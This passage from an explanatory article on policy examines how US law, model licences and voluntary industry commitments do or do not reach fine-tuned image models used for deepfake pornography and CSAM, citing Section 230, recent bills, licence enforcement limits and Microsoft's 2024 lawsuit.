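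Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most civil lawsuits over what users upload, though not from federal criminal law. It probably covers a stored adapter, but it is less clear whether it covers a picture that the platform's own machines generate. Since January 2026, however, California law has allowed claims against businesses that knowingly help keep a deepfake pornography service running, which could include the payment companies whose pressure changed Civitai.

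The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, which would let people sue over sexual fakes of themselves. The ENFORCE Act, introduced in 2025, would bring the penalties for obscene AI images of children closer to those for photographs. Both bills deal with people who make or share images, so neither would fill the gap in the law on model files.

### Licences and voluntary promises

The licence for the first Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, among other things. Like Waifu Diffusion's licence, it must accompany any derivative, so its terms formally apply to every fine-tune and merge. But normally only the licensor can enforce them. A woman whose likeness a deepfake model reproduces is not a party to the licence, and a developer has little commercial reason to sue an anonymous hobbyist on her behalf.

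The legal basis for such a suit is also uncertain. A licence is easiest to enforce when the licensor owns a copyright that the user would otherwise infringe. An automatic process calculates a model's weights, and American copyright protects only works with a human author, so it may not cover the weights. The developer could then sue for breach of contract, but someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to the licence.

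No developer appears to have taken a user to court for breaking the use restrictions of an open image model. Companies do act when misuse affects their own business or servers. Anlatan complained to Google within weeks about copies of NovelAI's stolen weights. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group over access to its hosted AI service. It alleged that the group had used stolen customer credentials to get in and had sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft could cut off the credentials, and it got a court order to seize a website. Its case rested largely on computer fraud claims, which would not work against someone running downloaded weights at home.

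The 2024 Safety by Design commitments cover hosts as well as base developers, and Civitai signed them too. Signatories promised to clean their training data, to assess whether models can produce CSAM before releasing them, and to keep their services from spreading tools made to produce it. They also agreed to publish updates on their progress.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which organised the commitments, can publicise a failure but cannot fine a company or order it to remove a model. In the United States, the FTC could treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice if it showed that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. It does not appear to have brought such a case over these commitments. The payment processors had more influence over Civitai because they could stop it from taking money.
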